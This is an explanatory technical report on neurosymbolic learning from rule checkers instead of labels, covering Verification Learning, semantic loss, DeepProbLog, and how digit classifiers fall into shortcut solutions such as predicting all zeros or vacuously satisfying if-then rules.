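# Shortcut solutions when a network learns from a consistency check instead of labels

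## Training a network with a rule checker instead of labels

A neural network that recognises handwritten digits normally learns from labelled examples. A person records which digit each picture shows, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match these labels. Labels are expensive, and for some problems training can instead use a rule that the correct outputs must obey. If a row of pictures shows a sum and its result, the correct reading has to add up, so training can reward readings that add up without anybody labelling a picture. Such a system is called neurosymbolic because it uses a neural network to turn raw input into symbols and applies explicit rules to those symbols.

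The method's weakness is that a network can learn to produce incorrect readings that never break the rule, an outcome researchers call a shortcut. Because the rule is the only training signal, the error doesn't show up in that signal.

*Verification Learning* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains its method with pictures of four handwritten digits, 9, 8, 1 and 7, which form the equation 9+8=17. (Sums below 10 get a leading zero, as in 2+3=05.) None of the pictures is labelled, including the two that make up the sum. The trainer knows only that the pictures, read in order, make a true equation. That is still some information, because somebody had to assemble the pictures so that every equation in the training data is true.

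### From a guess to a training target

For each picture, the network outputs ten symbol probabilities, one per digit, which sum to one. If the pictures had labels, training would use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit. This loss is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training would then adjust the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Without labels, this loss can't be computed because the formula requires knowing the correct digit.

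Verification Learning supplies one using a verifier, a function that takes a sequence of predicted symbols and returns true if the sequence obeys the rules and false otherwise. For addition, the verifier is a few lines of Python that split the list of digits into three numbers, add the first two and compare the result with the third. The verifier doesn't indicate which digit is wrong, and it need not be differentiable, because training never computes how its output would change with a small change in the input.

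Suppose that a half-trained network gives the following probabilities, invented here for illustration, and zero to every other digit.

| Picture | Most probable digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| a 9 | 9 (0.7) | 4 (0.3) |
| an 8 | 3 (0.6) | 8 (0.4) |
| a 1 | 1 (0.9) | 0 (0.1) |
| a 7 | 7 (0.8) | 2 (0.2) |

The score of a sequence is the product of its four probabilities. The best-scoring sequence is 9, 3, 1, 7, with a score of 0.302. It represents 9+3=17, so the verifier returns false. The next best is 9, 8, 1, 7, with a score of 0.202. It passes, so the search stops and this sequence becomes the pseudo-label, a training target chosen by the learning procedure. The procedure then trains the network on it as it would on a human label. The cross-entropy summed over the four pictures is minus the natural logarithm of 0.202, or about 1.60. Most of it comes from the second picture, where the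 network gave the 8 a probability of only 0.4. The update raises that probability, and the procedure moves on to the next equation.

Here the rule corrected a mistake, but only because the network was already mostly right. If the table's row for the last picture instead gave 0.55 to 7 and 0.45 to 2, the best guess would still be 9, 3, 1, 7 and would still fail, but the runner-up would be 9, 3, 1, 2. Since 9+3=12 is true, the verifier would return true, and training would push the network towards reading the 8 as a 3 and the 7 as a 2. The pseudo-label is the valid sequence to which the network gives the highest probability, which may not be the correct one.

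Ten digits in four places make 10,000 sequences, and longer inputs make far more, so the method needs a way to visit sequences in order of score without listing them all. It starts from the sequence of best guesses. Each sequence has at most one successor per position, made by replacing the symbol there with the next most probable one. When a sequence fails the check, its successors go into a heap, a data structure that returns its highest-scoring entry without sorting the rest, and the search tries that entry next. This visits sequences in the right order because replacing a symbol with a less probable one never raises the score. Every sequence after the first therefore has a predecessor that scores at least as high, and that predecessor leaves the heap and adds its successors before the sequence is due. If the first valid sequence is the K-th one tried, Jia and colleagues give the heap's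 running time as on the order of K log K, plus some sorting of symbols within positions. The time saved depends on K. In the addition example, even a ranking unrelated to validity would reach one of the 100 valid equations after about 99 tries on average. The search could take far longer with a rule that almost every sequence breaks.

The ordering extends an algorithm that some of the same researchers designed for abductive learning in *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (Jia, Han and colleagues, 2025). Abductive learning also trains on pseudo-labels, but it starts from a known final label, such as the correct sum. It looks for the symbols closest to the network's prediction that also imply that label (*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026). Verification Learning drops the final label and requires only that the symbols be consistent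 with one another.

The same search works with any verifier. Jia and colleagues tested it on addition in every number base from 2 to 10 and on three other tasks. In the sorting task, the verifier checks that a row of digits strictly increases. In the string-matching task, it checks that symbols come in ascending runs of equal length, and in the chess task, that at least one piece on the board attacks another. They trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, for ten passes over the data. They also rescaled its probabilities so that each symbol came up about as often as expected, a step called distribution alignment. In most number bases, the trained network read nearly every digit correctly. The search needs no answer key, so it can also run after training to replace an invalid prediction with the most probable valid one.

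### Adding up every valid reading

Verification Learning commits to one valid sequence per equation. The main alternative takes all of them at once. Writing *V* for the verifier and *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) for the probability of symbol *s*ᵢ at position *i*, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sum_{s\,:\,V(s)=\text{true}} \;\prod_i p_i(s_i).$$

The sum is the probability that a sequence drawn at random from the network's outputs would pass the check. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) derived a loss of this form from a short list of axioms and named it semantic loss. When the rule allows only one sequence, semantic loss reduces to the ordinary cross-entropy for that sequence, so learning from labels is a special case. Any output that satisfies the rule with certainty has zero loss. Xu and colleagues describe this property as desirable, and it is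 when the rule supplements labels, but it also allows a shortcut to reach zero loss.

With the probabilities in the table above, four sequences are valid:

- 9+8=17, with probability 0.202
- 9+3=12, with probability 0.076
- 4+8=12, with probability 0.022
- 4+3=07, with probability 0.014

The probabilities of the four valid readings total 0.313, which gives a loss of about 1.16. The gradient of the loss weights each valid reading by its share of that total, so training pulls the network 64% towards the true reading and 24% towards 9+3=12, with the remainder split between the other two. This is gentler than training on only the most probable valid reading, and a single step does less damage when that reading is wrong. But training still pushes hardest towards valid readings that already have a high probability, whether or not they are true.

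*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea within a programming language. It extends a probabilistic version of the logic language Prolog so that a neural network can supply the probabilities of some facts. Its best-known test was digit addition, where only the sum was labelled. Given pictures of a 9 and an 8 with the label 17, the program computed the probability of 17 as the probability of (9, 8) plus that of (8, 9). Training minimised the cross-entropy between that probability and one. The network learned to classify digits even though no individual digit had a label. According to Marconato and colleagues, semantic loss and DeepProbLog have the same effect on the network once training reaches the optimum, because both lead it to produce symbols that comply with the rules.

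Summing the probabilities of all valid sequences can involve too many terms to be practical. The calculation is an instance of weighted model counting, which is intractable in general. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) uses Sudoku as an example. An 81-cell grid can be filled in 9⁸¹ ways, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid, and the paper reports that no existing exact method can compress the Sudoku rule into a form small enough to use. A common approximation is to treat the parts of a rule as independent and multiply their probabilities, but the result can be arbitrarily far from the true probability.

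Jia and colleagues say they pick a single sequence to avoid this computation. For decimal addition, they measured training times of 42,391 seconds with DeepProbLog and 116 seconds with their own method. Much of that gap probably comes from the software, because an equation like 9+8=17 has only 100 valid readings and adding up 100 products is quick. But the amount of computation is a serious problem for rules as large as Sudoku's.

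### How much a known sum gives away

Removing the label from the sum makes the search much larger. When the sum is given as the number 17, the network has two pictures to read, which allows 10² = 100 sequences, and only (9, 8) and (8, 9) fit. When the sum is given as pictures, the network has four to read, which allows 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences. Each of the 100 possible pairs of digits has exactly one correct sum, so 100 of these sequences are valid, but 99 of them misread the pictures.

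Some labelled sums narrow down the digits even more than 17 does. A sum of 0 has to be 0+0 and a sum of 18 has to be 9+9, so these sums effectively label both pictures. Once the network can recognise a 0, it can use a sum of 1 to identify the 1, and then work up to larger digits in the same way. Jia and colleagues conclude that much of the reported success of neurosymbolic learning comes from labels like these, which supervise the digits indirectly.

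Labelled sums do not rule out shortcuts, though. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a training set with two equations, 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right and all four digits wrong. Adding more equations rules out such a reading, since the network has to read each digit the same way in all of them. The number of valid readings of one equation is therefore a poor guide to the number of shortcuts. Most of the 99 wrong readings of 9+8=17 fail as soon as a 9 or an 8 appears in another sum. A wrong reading is a shortcut only if the network could apply it to every equation in the data without breaking the rule.

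### Label leakage: the case of SATNet

Labels can also get into training by accident. Jia and colleagues take the term "label leakage" from the best-known case, which involved SATNet, a network layer introduced in 2019 that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers trained it on 9,000 "visual Sudoku" puzzles, in which the given digits are handwritten pictures, and reported that it solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, while conventional networks solved none. The result appeared to show that a network could learn to read digits and play Sudoku at the same time, using only puzzles and their solutions. The SATNet paper won an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

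Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first published in 2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found the leak in the released code. The loss compared the whole output grid with the whole solved grid, including the cells given in the puzzle. This is harmless when the given digits enter as symbols, because they pass through unchanged and add nothing to the loss, but when they enter as pictures, the comparison effectively provides a label for each one. Chang and colleagues masked the given cells, so that the loss covered only the cells the system had to fill in, and reran the experiment with ten random starting points. On ordinary Sudoku, test accuracy was 97.6% with or without the mask. On visual Sudoku, masking reduced accuracy to 0% on both training and test puzzles, and the part of the network that read the digits never did better than chance.

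Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the digit reader first learned to classify pictures from those labels, and accuracy on the puzzles rose above zero only afterwards. The apparent joint learning was ordinary supervised learning followed by rule learning.

Later researchers have used the corrected task as a test. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, called it ungrounded visual Sudoku and raised accuracy on it from 0% to 64.8%. They first sorted the pictures into nine groups by appearance, without labels, and then learned which group stood for which digit while learning the rules. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, also train on visual Sudoku without labels for the given digits. Both methods still use labels for the cells to be filled in,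 so they use more supervision than Verification Learning.

SATNet had to learn its rules, whereas a verifier has them built in, so SATNet's failure does not show that learning from a verifier must fail. It does show that a respectable score on the whole task can obscure what the network learned from. Jia and colleagues stretch the term when they apply it to addition, because the sum was always an open part of that task and was not left in the loss by mistake. In both cases, an experimenter who wants to know what a network can learn from a rule alone has to remove every label it could be learning from instead.

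### Kinds of shortcut solution

A shortcut solution is a way of assigning symbols to inputs that satisfies the verifier and the loss but is not the intended one. Jia and colleagues use "shortcut" for any valid reading of a single equation other than the true one. Marconato and colleagues use "reasoning shortcut" for a whole system that gives correct final answers from wrongly assigned symbols. This wider sense is more useful for judging a trained network, and it requires defining the symbol map, which is the function from true symbols to predicted symbols that the network carries out. The intended symbol map sends every symbol to itself.

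A collapse is a shortcut in which inputs that should get different symbols get the same one, as when a network reads the rooks and bishops on a chessboard as queens. The extreme case is the constant solution, in which every input gets the same symbol. On an addition task, a network that reads every picture as 0 always outputs 0+0=00, which passes the check. A relabelling keeps the symbols distinct but swaps their names. For example, a solved Sudoku still obeys the rules if every 3 is swapped with every 7. Vacuous satisfaction means obeying an if-then rule by making its "if" part false for every input. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) illustrates this with the rule that a picture which looks like a 9 when turned upside down must be a 6. A network can satisfy that rule by never reading a turned picture as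 a 9.

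## Why predicting all zeros solves digit addition

Suppose a network gives the digit 0 a probability of one for every picture, and the next training example shows 9+8=17. The best-scoring sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, which the verifier accepts because 0+0=00 is true. The search stops at its first attempt, and the pseudo-label is identical to the network's prediction. Because the network gives each digit in that sequence a probability of one, the cross-entropy and the semantic loss are both exactly zero.

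This calculation doesn't use the pictures, so the loss is zero for every other equation in the training data too. The average loss is therefore zero, leaving no error for training to correct.

A network that reads every digit correctly and with certainty has zero loss, the same as the all-zero network, so the loss can't distinguish them. In practice, the all-zero network can even have the lower loss. Classifiers normally compute probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly one, so both losses only approach zero. If the all-zero network gives 0 a probability of 0.999 each time, its loss is about 0.004 per equation. A network that reads handwriting will sometimes be less certain about an untidy digit, and a single correct reading with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.36 to its loss.

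*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) includes a task with three unlabelled pictures of digits, the third showing the sum of the first two, as in 3+5=8. When nothing was added to the loss, the network quickly learned to predict 0 for every digit.

### The all-zero solution in published scores

Jia and colleagues ran DeepProbLog on the four-picture task as a baseline for their own method. In base 10 it classified 21.47% of the digits correctly, and a network that always predicts zero would score almost the same. The result is therefore not good evidence of partial learning, even though guessing among ten digits would give only 10%.

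If every pair of addends is equally common and the score counts all four pictures, predicting all zeros in base 10 scores 21.25%. The first addend, the second addend and the final digit are each 0 in 10 of the 100 equations, and the carry, shown in the third picture, is 0 in 55. The score is the average of these four rates. In base *B*, the same reasoning gives (*B*+7)/(8*B*).

| Base | All-zero network, calculated (%) | DeepProbLog, reported by Jia and colleagues (%) |
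|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.25 | 53.53 |
| 3 | 41.67 | 40.42 |
| 4 | 34.38 | 33.67 |
| 5 | 30.00 | 29.86 |
| 6 | 27.08 | 27.51 |
| 7 | 25.00 | 25.46 |
| 8 | 23.44 | 23.63 |
| 9 | 22.22 | 22.52 |
| 10 | 21.25 | 21.47 |

From base 5 upwards, the two columns differ by less than half a percentage point. I am guessing how Jia and colleagues built and scored the task, but nine near-matches in a row are hard to explain any other way, so DeepProbLog almost certainly collapsed in every base.

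### Which symbol maps survive

Addition might allow many other shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count shortcuts by finding which symbol maps give an acceptable result on every training example. A short calculation, made for this report and not taken from the cited papers, finds every such map for unlabelled addition.

Write α for the symbol map, so that α(7) is the network's reading of a 7. The calculation assumes that the network applies the same map in all four positions and reads every picture of a given digit alike. It also assumes that the training data cover every equation *a*+*b*=(*c*₁*c*₀) in base *B*, where *c*₁ is the carry and *c*₀ the final digit. A map survives if, for all of these equations,

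$$\alpha(a)+\alpha(b)=B\,\alpha(c_1)+\alpha(c_0).$$

Start with 0+0=00. The condition becomes 2α(0)=(*B*+1)α(0), and because *B* is at least 2, this forces α(0)=0.

Next, adding 1 to any digit *k* smaller than the largest gives a single digit with a leading zero, so the condition is α(*k*)+α(1)=*B*α(0)+α(*k*+1). The α(0) term vanishes, which leaves α(*k*+1)=α(*k*)+α(1). Each step up the digits adds α(1), so α(*k*)=*k*·α(1).

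The network reads the largest digit, *B*−1, as (*B*−1)·α(1). This reading must also be a digit, so it can't exceed *B*−1, which means α(1) must be 0 or 1. The network reads every digit correctly if α(1)=1 and reads every digit as 0 if α(1)=0. These are the only two maps that satisfy all the equations.

In base 10 there are 10¹⁰ maps from digits to digits, and the addition rule eliminates all but two, the correct map and the map that sends every digit to 0. It rules out every relabelling and every partial merger of digits, so by this measure addition is an excellent rule to learn from. The only ambiguity left is whether the network classifies a 1 as a 1 or as a 0. The result also holds for the three-picture task in DeepProbLog, because the argument uses no equation with a carry.

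Blends of the two maps don't reach zero loss. Suppose a network splits its probability equally between the correct digit and 0 for each picture in 9+8=17. It then gives equal probability to 16 sequences, of which only 9+8=17 and 0+0=00 are valid, so the semantic loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Marconato and colleagues note more generally that a mixture of two optimal solutions is also optimal under semantic loss, but that a network which predicts each symbol independently often can't express the mixture. To mix these two solutions with zero loss, the network would have to read either all four pictures as 0 or none of them.

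Jia and colleagues reach a more reassuring result for addition, an upper bound of 0% on the error that the rule can cause by itself, however much data there is. They consider only permutations, which rearrange the ten digits without merging any. Of the 3,628,800 permutations, only the correct one obeys the addition rule, which agrees with the calculation above. The all-zero map isn't a permutation, and they exclude it by separately assuming that the network predicts each symbol about as often as the symbol occurs. The 0% bound therefore depends on that assumption, and the DeepProbLog scores show what can happen without it.

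Automated checks can also miss this shortcut. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat each rule instance as a constraint on the symbol map and use a logic solver to list the maps that satisfy all of them. The solver can run with or without the requirement that the map be one-to-one, although most of their theorems assume it. For unlabelled addition, the solver would return the all-zero map if run without the requirement, but with it would find no shortcut and report the task as safe.

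The argument doesn't need data that cover every equation. In base 10 the calculation used nine of the 100 equations, namely 0+0=00 and the eight from 1+1=02 to 8+1=09. With too few equations, though, other maps also satisfy the consistency check. If the data contain only sums up to 4, the largest digit is 4, and α(1)=2 becomes possible because 4·2=8 is still a digit. The network can then read every digit as its double and turn 1+2=03 into 2+4=06. Adding the equation 4+1=05 rules out this map, since 5 would have to become 10, which is not a digit.

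### Networks that know the position or see the whole equation

The assumption of one map for all positions has a much larger effect. It holds when a network receives one picture at a time, without the picture's position in the equation. If the network receives all four pictures at once, it can output 1, 2, 0, 3 every time, whatever the pictures show. This reads as 1+2=03, which is true, so the loss is again zero. Any of the other 99 valid equations would also give zero loss.

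The network doesn't need the other pictures as input, only the position of the current one. It can then output 1 for every first picture, 2 for every second, 0 for every third and 3 for every fourth. If each position can have its own map, and we again assume all 100 decimal equations, exactly 101 sets of maps pass the consistency check: the correct one and the 100 that each output a single fixed equation.

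Raising the first addend by one and lowering the second by one leaves the sum unchanged, so the network's reading of either addend must change by the same step each time that addend rises by one. Nine such steps have to fit between 0 and 9, so the step is 1, 0 or −1. A step of 1 gives the correct reading, and a step of 0 makes the network read every example as the same equation. A step of −1 cannot work. The network would read each addend as nine minus its value and each sum as 18 minus its value, so it would read the true sums from 0 to 9 as 18 down to 9. These sums all have the same picture in third position, a 0, but the network would have to read it as 1 for the sums from 0 to 8 and as 0 for 9.

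Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the maps that pass when a network processes the whole input at once. True readings that share a label form a group, and a map passes if it sends each reading to any member of its own group. A group of *n* readings therefore allows *n*ⁿ possibilities, and the total is the product over all groups. When the label is the sum of two digits, there are 19 groups, one for each sum from 0 to 18, and the product is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. Without labels, the 100 valid equations form one group, so the total is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰.

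| What the network can use | Maps that pass | Fixed outputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, without its position | 2 | 1 |
| One picture and its position | 101 | 100 |
| All four pictures together | 10²⁰⁰ | 100 |

Marconato and colleagues also tested the effect of this freedom on addition, using labelled sums and training data that included all 100 digit pairs. For each of three neurosymbolic methods, they trained networks from different starting points until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. When one network read both digits together, it learned a shortcut in 96.7% of runs with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with semantic loss and 100% with logic tensor networks, which use fuzzy logic to measure how well a prediction obeys the rules. When the same small network read each digit separately, it learned a shortcut in 0% of runs with all three methods.

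A fixed output can't succeed in that experiment, because it would give every pair of digits the same sum. The result therefore concerns the other shortcuts open to a joint network, such as reading 9+8 as 8+9. With labelled sums and one shared map α, each equation of the form *c*+*c* fixes the reading of *c*, because α(*c*)+α(*c*) has to equal 2*c*, so no shortcut remains. If the sum is instead a pair of unlabelled pictures, the all-zero solution is still possible even with a shared map.

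### A test for constant solutions

Before any training, you can easily check whether a rule allows a constant solution by putting the same symbol in every position and running the verifier, once for each symbol. For addition in base *B*, a symbol *s* passes only if 2*s*=(*B*+1)*s*, so only 0 passes. In base 10, for example, 1+1=11 is false.

| Rule | Symbols that pass in every position |
|---|---|
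| Addition | 0 only |
| Each digit is larger than the one before | None |
| No digit is smaller than the one before | All ten |
| Symbols come in ascending runs of equal length | All |
| Sudoku | None |
| If the turned picture is a 9, the upright one is a 6 | All except 9 |

The second and third rules differ by one character of code. Jia and colleagues' sorting verifier rejects a sequence if any digit is less than or equal to its predecessor, so any sequence with a repeated digit fails. If the check used "less than" instead, every constant sequence would pass. Their string-matching verifier accepts every constant sequence because it sets no minimum number of runs and treats a row of identical symbols as one run.

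In Sudoku, a constant prediction fails because it puts nine equal digits in a row, although the rules can't detect a consistent swap of two digits. The if-then rule accepts nine of the ten constants because they make its "if" part false. The chess verifier receives the square of each piece along with its predicted type, so each constant has to be tested on every board in the data. For example, calling every piece a queen passes whenever two pieces share a row, column or diagonal, but fails on a board where the only attack comes from a knight.

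DeepProbLog's scores on two of these tasks fit the test. On sorting, where no constant passes, it classified between 95.93% and 97.12% of digits correctly for rows of four to six pictures. On string matching, where every constant passes, it scored 16.72% with six symbols and 10.25% with ten, very close to the one in six and one in ten that a constant answer would get. Random guessing would score the same, so these figures alone don't prove that the network collapsed to a constant. Training can also fail when no constant passes. On sorting, DeepProbLog fell to 39.36% for rows of seven, and a version of abductive learning scored 10.20% for rows of four.

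A relation between variables that can be 0 or 1 is called "0-valid" if it holds when all of them are 0. The term comes from Thomas Schaefer's 1978 classification of which satisfiability problems are easy to solve. If every relation in a problem is 0-valid, setting every variable to 0 solves it. Addition has the same property with ten digits in place of two values, because 0 + 0 = 0. A network can therefore satisfy the addition check by predicting all zeros, without learning what the pictures show.

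The test also takes little compute, since it runs the verifier once per symbol. Finding shortcuts in general is much harder. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules leaves only the intended one-to-one map is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. If a rule passes the constant test, a network that reads one picture at a time without knowing its position can't satisfy the rule by ignoring the pictures. But a network with more information can output a fixed valid sequence for any rule that has one. It can answer 0, 1, 2, 3 to every sorting example or, if it has to read a complete Sudoku grid, return the same solved grid every time.

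### Why more unlabelled data does not help

More data removes some shortcuts, but it cannot remove the all-zero map. Takemura and colleagues point out that adding constraints can only shrink the set of surviving maps, and the doubling map disappeared as soon as the data included 4+1=05. But a new equation removes a map only if the map turns it into something false, and the all-zero map turns every equation into 0+0=00. The verifier receives only the predictions, not the pictures, so it repeats the same check for every equation, and further equations add nothing to the loss.

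Equations marked as false would reveal the all-zero network's error. Given pictures of 2+3=07 marked as false, the network would still produce 0+0=00, and the verifier would return true, contradicting the mark. However, these marks are labels, and data containing only true equations can't provide this contradiction.

In *Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training* (2023), Sansone and Manhaeve trained DeepProbLog on the three-picture task with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 true equations, five times at each size. More data did not improve accuracy, which was 0.10 on separate test digits at all three sizes, with no variation between runs to two decimal places. They also scored how much information the predictions carried about the true digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.00 each time. In a 2024 follow-up, *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based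 Models*, they again found an accuracy of 0.10 at each size when they trained on the rule alone.

The larger data sets contained enough information to learn the digits. When Sansone and Manhaeve added other training objectives to the rule, including one that discourages the network from putting every picture in the same class, accuracy rose from 0.25 with 100 equations to 0.98 with 10,000.

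## Satisfying an if-then rule by never triggering it

An if-then rule allows many more shortcuts than the addition check because it holds whenever its "if" part is false. One example is the earlier rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it must be a 6. Here, *P* means "the network classifies the turned picture as a 9" and *Q* means "the network classifies the upright picture as a 6".

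| *P* | *Q* | *P*→*Q* |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The rule is equivalent to "not *P*, or *Q*", where *P* is "the turned picture is a 9" and *Q* is "the upright picture is a 6". A verifier therefore rejects a network's answers only when they make *P* true and *Q* false. Both should be true for a picture of a 6 and false for a picture of a 4. A network that satisfies the rule vacuously keeps *P* false for 6s too, so it learns nothing about them from the rule.

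### Where the gradient goes

Suppose the network gives *P* a probability of *p* and *Q* a probability of *q*. If the two readings are independent, the network breaks the rule with probability *p*(1−*q*), so the semantic loss is

$$L = -\log(1 - p + pq).$$

Training can reduce this loss by lowering *p* or raising *q*. Suppose *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.01. *q* is small because the labelled examples in the experiments below contain no 6s, so each one makes the network less likely to answer 6.

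Training changes *p* and *q* indirectly, by adjusting the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A small change in a score moves *p* in proportion to *p*(1−*p*) and *q* in proportion to *q*(1−*q*). Taking derivatives with respect to the scores shows that the push lowering the score for 9 and the push raising the score for 6 are in the ratio (1−*p*) to *q*. Here that is 0.3 to 0.01, so the push toward unlearning the turned 9 is thirty times as strong as the push toward learning the 6.

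The two pushes are equal when *p*+*q* = 1. With *q* at 0.01, the network would have to give the turned 9 a probability above 99% before the rule raised *Q* more than it lowered *P*. The imbalance also grows during training, because the push on the 6 weakens as *p* falls. At *p* = 0 the loss is zero and the rule has no further effect.

### Implication bias

He, Dai and Li (2022) call this tendency implication bias in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They demonstrated it on points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape. The network had labels for the shapes and one rule, that if a point is blue, it is a circle. Before training on the rule, it predicted the colours correctly. Afterwards it didn't call any point blue. Most points were neither blue nor circular, and each pushed the network slightly towards making the "if" part false. In one version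 of the experiment, the network also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for them.

Some of this bias is unavoidable because a smooth score for the rule must be 1 when *P* and *Q* are both false and 0 when only *P* is true, so somewhere in between it must fall as *P* becomes more probable.

Lowering *P* is also usually the right correction. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) illustrate this in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* with the rule that all ravens are black. Far more things are neither black nor ravens than are ravens, so if a network classifies something as a raven that isn't black, "raven" is probably the mistake. They trained a digit classifier using rules such as "two pictures that both show a zero show the same digit" and labels for 1% of the pictures. With the formula above, 92% of the gradient from the rules went into lowering "if" parts, and 99% of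 that was in the right direction. Accuracy rose from 95.0% without the rules to 96.9%. When they used a version of implication that never lowers the "if" part, accuracy fell to 90.6%, so blocking that part of the gradient is a poor remedy.

He and colleagues instead change how much each example counts. Examples with a small loss on a rule are mostly ones the rule doesn't apply to, so their method either ignores losses below a threshold or squares every loss, which shrinks the small ones most. They tested it on addition equations in which photographs from ten classes stood for the digits. The knowledge base had 100 rules, such as "if the first picture is a 5 and the second a 2, the third is a 0 and the fourth a 7". Each equation should trigger only one of these rules, and training on the other 99 can lower the truth values the network assigns to their "if" parts. With one labelled picture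 per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary fuzzy-logic loss, 67.9% with semantic loss and 85.8% with the best reweighted losses. On a second task, with weaker rules such as "sharks are fish", reweighting gained at most 1.6 percentage points over training without rules.

Reweighting deals with the many irrelevant examples, but it does little for a picture of a 6 whose rotated version the network classifies as a 9. The loss on that picture is large, so it keeps its influence, and the gradient can still favour lowering *P*.

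### The missing 6

Li, Liu and colleagues built an experiment around such pictures in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024, first presented in 2023). They trained LeNet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after removing the labels of all the 6s and adding the rule about turned 9s. The training is semi-supervised, meaning that only some of the pictures have labels. The labels cover nine digits, and the network has to learn the tenth from the rule. The rule is usable only because of those labels, since the network has to learn what a 9 looks like before it can recognize that a turned 6 resembles one.

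When Li and colleagues trained the network without the rule, it read about 73% of the turned 6s as 9s, so the rule had many chances to apply. They then added the rule using five existing methods, including semantic loss and DeepProbLog. With each method, the network read fewer turned 6s as 9s but did not learn to recognise any upright 6s.

Their remedy gives each part of the rule its own weight. In its simplest form, the cost is

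$$\tau\,p + (1-\tau)(1-q),$$

where *p* measures how far the network is from satisfying "not *P*", and 1−*q* how far it is from satisfying *Q*. The weights τ and 1−τ, which Li and colleagues call dual variables, start out equal. Training adjusts them along with the network, shifting weight towards the part that is closer to being satisfied. Their final values therefore record how the network obeys the rule: τ near 1 means that it avoids the turned 9, and τ near 0 means that it recognises the 6.

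The weights also change the gradient. Under semantic loss, the gradient on *q* shrinks as *p* falls, but here it depends only on 1−τ and persists even if *P* is already false. The method also sets the rule's strength relative to the labels automatically, using the rule's average loss at each step.

Li and colleagues present an accuracy of 98.8% as a result for class 6, but it must cover all ten digits, because the network trained without the rule scored 89.4% on the same measure while recognising no 6s. With the rule, accuracy on the 6s alone was 97.7%. On USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, the network trained on MNIST recognised 75.2% of the 6s.

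### A comparison that did not reproduce the remedy

Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment in 2026 with seven methods, running each one ten times. Every training example contained a labelled picture of another digit, an unlabelled 6 and the same 6 turned upside down. The rule therefore applied only to real 6s, for which lowering *P* is the wrong correction. They also ran the reverse task, in which the 9s have no labels and a picture that looks like a 6 when turned must be a 9.

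NeurASP connects a network to a solver for logic programs, DeepStochLog expresses rules as a grammar whose steps have probabilities, and the matrix encoding is Takemura and Inoue's own method. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Turned 6s not read as 9 (MNIST) | 6s recognised (MNIST) | 6s recognised (USPS) | 9s recognised in reverse task (MNIST) | 9s recognised in reverse task (USPS) |
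|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 96.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic tensor networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 10.7 |
| Matrix encoding | 77.7 | 92.3 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 19.4 |

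The failure of semantic loss and DeepProbLog is now well established, since two research groups found it independently. With semantic loss, the shortcut probably also reduced accuracy on a digit that had labels. Accuracy over all ten digits was 76.1% with the rule and 88.4% without it. The drop is roughly the size you would expect if the network had stopped recognising upright 9s, which make up about a tenth of the pictures.

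A score of zero doesn't always indicate a shortcut. In the reverse task on MNIST, DeepProbLog recognised no 9s, but it had failed to learn the rule, which it followed for only 31.2% of turned 9s and broke for the rest by reading them as 6s.

The two successful methods did much worse on USPS, where both recognised fewer than a fifth of the 9s. On MNIST, the matrix encoding was also much weaker on the 9s than on the 6s, so its success depends on which digit is missing.

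### Why the dual variables may have failed

Takemura and Inoue based their dual-variable runs on Li and colleagues' code but don't explain why the result changed from 97.7% to 0%. One difference is that they trained for far fewer updates. Li and colleagues made 60 passes over the data in batches of 128 pictures, or about 28,000 updates if they used all 60,000 MNIST training pictures. Takemura and Inoue made five passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 1,600 updates.

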